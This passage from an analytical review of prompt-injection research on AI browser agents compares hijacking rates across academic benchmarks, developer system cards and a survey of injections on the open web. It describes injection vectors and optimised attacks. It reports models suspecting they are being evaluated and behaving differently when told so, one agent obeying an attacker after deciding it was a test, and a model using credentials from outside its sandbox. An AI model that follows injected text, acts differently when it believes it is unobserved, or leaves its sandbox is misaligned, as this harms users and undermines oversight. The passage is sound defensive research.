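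Saban's browser results also include an exception. In a separate test of 50 cases from VPI-Bench, which presents attacks through what the agent sees on screen, pop-ups diverted the agent in 1 of 30 cases, and malicious emails and chat messages did so in 5 of 20 (25%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 47%). In most of those cases the agent went to an outside site such as Google Drive but got no further than the login page, so the attacker gained nothing. An attacker with a fake login page might have done better. The 140 runs in the headline figure don't include these cases.

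### Retired models and missing attack texts

Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a direct comparison with the older papers, but Anthropic withdrew the model before the study was finished. Because model withdrawals are a general problem, Saban checked whether the main results of six earlier papers could still be reproduced. According to the audit, four of them used a retired model and attack texts that the researchers never released.

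The number four is debatable. Saban's table marks the models in two of those papers only as "mixed", meaning that some are still available. The table also lists *WASP*'s texts as unreleased, yet *WebTrap* ran *WASP*'s templates on its own site. The broader complaint is fair, because a success rate depends on the exact model and wording, and nobody can measure it again from a description of the technique.

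Saban argues from the audit that the high published rates come mainly from wording found by automated optimisation, which no hand-written imitation can match. This explanation fits RL-Hammer, which trains one model to write injections against another and reached 98% on GPT-4o, but not *WASP*, which used hand-written templates. The 58.3% rate Saban quotes for *WASP* is the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet began pursuing the attacker's goal. The agent completed that goal in only 6% of cases, and a fall from 6% to zero would be far too small to detect in four runs.

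Better training of newer models is at least as good an explanation for the missing successes. A fair test would run both the original optimised texts and the hand-written imitations on the same old and new models. The old models have been withdrawn, so half of that test can no longer be run.

### Agents that suspect a test

Even results that replicate perfectly may not hold for agents in use, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *WARP* examined this in 4,608 runs, with six frontier models on *DoomArena*, *WASP*, *AgentDojo* and *InjecAgent*. When asked what each run was for, the models classed more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned without being asked that they might be in a test.

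The first of these findings needs a comparison with real browsing sessions, because a model asked whether something is a test may be inclined to answer yes even if it never considered the question while working. The unprompted remarks are better evidence that models think about testing during a task.

To test whether such suspicions change behaviour, the researchers told the agent in some runs that it was being evaluated. This lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points on *DoomArena*, where Boisvert and colleagues hide attack text in banners and pop-ups. *WARP* reports an ordinary rate of 22.3% on that benchmark. If that was the baseline for this experiment, the statement cut the rate roughly in half.

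Any extra text might affect attack success, because it makes the model's input longer, moves the user's request further from the planted text and gives the model something else to attend to. The researchers therefore also tried a statement of the same length that didn't mention evaluation. Attack success didn't fall, so the 10.9-point drop must be due to the content of the original statement rather than its length.

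This control doesn't show which part of the content matters. Telling an agent about an evaluation may work like a general warning to be careful, which could lower the rate even if the agent didn't distinguish tests from real use. Telling the agent that a real security team was watching a real session would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment also measures the effect of telling a model whether it is being tested, which may differ from the effect of the model guessing. A model that thinks nothing on the site is real could become more willing to follow the attacker. In one of Jia and colleagues' runs, the agent decided that the user's message might be a test and then changed the account password as the attacker wanted.

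*WARP* also reports that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell attacked runs from safe ones fairly well in an open model. This shows that the model's internal activity differs when an attack is present. It doesn't show that the activity differs between tests and real use, because a real attack might produce the same difference.

### How 0% and 80.7% can both be correct

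*WARP* then introduces its own benchmark, designed to be harder and to look less like a test. It has 50 tasks on WebArena Verified, a version of the WebArena sites. Attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time across the same six models, compared with 22.3% on *DoomArena* and 27.0% on *WASP*. This result does not contradict Saban's zero, because the two studies measured very different things.

| | Saban | *WARP* |
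|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | six frontier models |
| Sites | eight small sites built for the study | WebArena Verified |
| Attacks | fixed texts, written by hand | built by an adaptive pipeline |
| Result | 0 of 140 | 80.7% on average |

A different choice of models can explain only part of the gap. If *WARP*'s average of 80.7% weights its six models equally, their rates add up to about 484 percentage points. Any four models can contribute at most 400 of those, so the other two must average at least 42%. At most one model could therefore have had a rate close to zero, and if Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had both been among the six, at least one of them would have had a rate of 42% or more.

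The attack texts probably matter more. According to the paper, Saban's imitations use types of wording that developers have had time to train against. An adaptive method can keep only the wording that works. Repetition alone also has a large effect when an attacker needs only one success. If an attack worked 2.6% of the time, the highest rate compatible with Saban's 140 runs, and attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 63 attempts for an 80.7% chance of at least one success.

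Different rules for counting successes can widen the gap further. If a tester tries 100 attacks on each of ten pages, 138 of the 1,000 attacks might succeed, spread across five of the pages. The success rate is then 13.8% if the tester counts attacks and 50% if the tester counts pages where any attack worked. Both figures are correct, but a reader who didn't know the rule could think they conflict.

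The *WARP* pipeline made models less likely to class the tasks as tests, compared with a version without rewriting. But it also changed the tasks and the attacks, so the rise from 22.3% to 80.7% can't be attributed to realism alone. The explicit statement about evaluation changed the rate by 10.9 points, while the gap between the benchmarks is more than 50 points. Stronger attacks are more likely to be the main cause, though nobody has tested this directly.

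Tests have shown that a small set of fixed texts almost never worked on two particular models, and that explicitly mentioning evaluation can lower the measured hijacking rate. It is still conjecture that optimised wording explains the older results, that training has covered browsers better than coding, or that realistic tasks explain *WARP*'s high rate. The most useful next experiment would run Saban's texts and *WARP*'s on the same tasks, with the same models and number of attempts.

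### What developers report about their own models

Developers can test unreleased models and spend far more on attacks than most academics can. Their figures are also the ones customers are most likely to see. Anthropic publishes the most detail, including rates with and without safeguards, which are the extra protections it places around a model in its products.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
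|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, working from the screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The rows aren't comparable. The two browser rows, which Anthropic published in November 2025, give the share of all attacks that succeeded. The Opus 4.6 row gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 200 attempts. The Opus 4.8 row, from VentureBeat's account of that model's card, covers single attempts by an adaptive attacker.

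Safeguards made a large difference in the browser. With an older set of safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 10.8% of the time, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the newer set. A test of the model without safeguards therefore overstates the danger to people who use Anthropic's browser extension, though it may be about right for a company that builds an agent on the same model without comparable protection.

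Safeguards protected the screen-based agent much less once the attacker had 200 attempts. The attempts aren't independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the success rate reached only 78.6%. In some cases every version of the attack apparently fails, while in others one succeeds early.

The most striking improvement is in browser tests of two successive models. Attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6, according to Saban, who cites the later model's card. The attacker could make several attempts per scenario, which helps explain why 49.36% is so much higher than the 13.8% in the table. Saban doesn't say whether safeguards were on. Anthropic keeps its attack texts private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

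Progress since then hasn't been smooth. VentureBeat reported in its headline on the Opus 4.8 results that the browser agent was hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Sonnet 4.6, so either newer models aren't always more resistant or the tests had changed. There is some evidence that the tests had changed. Anthropic lists a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for weaknesses, among the injection tests in the Opus 4.8 card, and no such test appears in the contents list of the Sonnet 4.6 card.

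The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in browsers fell to 0% across 129 scenarios with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Because they aren't a random sample, it could be higher than that.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in coding and computer-use tests run without production safeguards. Resisting instructions injected by third parties and refusing harmful requests from users are different abilities, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

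OpenAI and Google disclose less. VentureBeat compared the companies' system cards up to May 2026 and found that OpenAI reported injection tests only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, while Google reported no injection test. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Without published results, customers have no developer's figure for how often a browser agent is hijacked, but the omission is not evidence that the model is weak.

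One test does cover several developers. The security firm Gray Swan runs a general prompt-injection benchmark that isn't limited to browsers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
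| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so a company could describe the same model as 97% or 80% resistant, depending on how many attempts it allowed. The figures for OpenAI's and Meta's models also come from the system card of a competitor, Anthropic. The benchmark belongs to an outside firm, which makes the comparison more credible, but Anthropic chose to publish a test on which its own models came first.

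Models may recognise developers' tests as tests, just as they may recognise academic ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

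A model may behave well in a test only because it expects to be watched, which makes such results difficult to interpret. In the same article's test with a weakened sandbox (a closed-off test system), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being watched is probably not the main reason for the improvement, at least in that test, because Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had almost the same rate, 3.3%.

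### Injections on the open web

All of these tests use attacks that researchers planted. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that other people had put on public websites. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of a large web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials that discuss prompt injection. Manual checks left 12,075 real instances on 9,676 pages.

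That is about eight pages in every million, spread across 285 of nearly 25 million websites, or roughly one in 87,000. Searches of two other databases, which catalog servers connected to the internet, raised the total to about 15,400 instances. Those searches looked only for servers with suspicious phrases, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

Most of the instances are very different from the attacks in benchmarks. The most common type is a request for random numbers, and others are requests for a story or an error message. Many seem intended to protect a site's content from automated copying or to expose bots. About 1,500 are meant to improve somebody's reputation. Benchmarks concentrate on attacks that delete projects, steal files or make unwanted purchases, which would harm a user much more.

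The people who placed the text also differ. In *WASP*, the attacker is an ordinary member who posts on somebody else's site. In the archive, site operators placed 80.6% of the instances, people who supplied content such as job advertisements placed 17.6%, and comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.8%. Counted by website, however, injections in user posts appear on 81 of the 285 sites, or 28%. A single operator can repeat one injection on thousands of pages, so the share of instances understates the threat from user posts.

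A web agent that works from screenshots or the accessibility tree would miss many of these injections. More than half of the operators' instances were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but browsers don't normally display.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by having 13 models summarise pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for a much milder outcome than hijacking, such as adding an odd sentence to a summary rather than deleting a project.

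Chen and colleagues replayed injections from real websites against agents, and these also rarely succeeded until other models had revised them. The injections now on the web may therefore be weak mainly because few people have written them for a particular agent and improved them after each failure.

Prevalence and success are separate quantities, and a user's risk depends on both. Over $N$ page visits, the expected number of hijackings is

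$$N \times e \times h$$

where $e$ is the share of visits in which the agent reads an injection and $h$ is the chance that it follows one. With eight injections per million pages and a 1% chance of compliance, an agent would be hijacked about once in 12 million visits. But that calculation assumes that agents visit pages at random and that attackers don't care which pages they use. A single injection in the reviews of a popular product could reach more agents than thousands on abandoned pages.

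The survey can't give a better value for $e$ because it finds only injections that contain known phrases, which an effective attack may avoid. A public archive also leaves out private email, chat messages and pages behind a login, where an agent with access to someone's accounts could do the most damage. Records from agents in use would be a better source. Chen and colleagues' collection comes from such records but contains only pages that automatic filters had flagged, so it too misses unnoticed injections.
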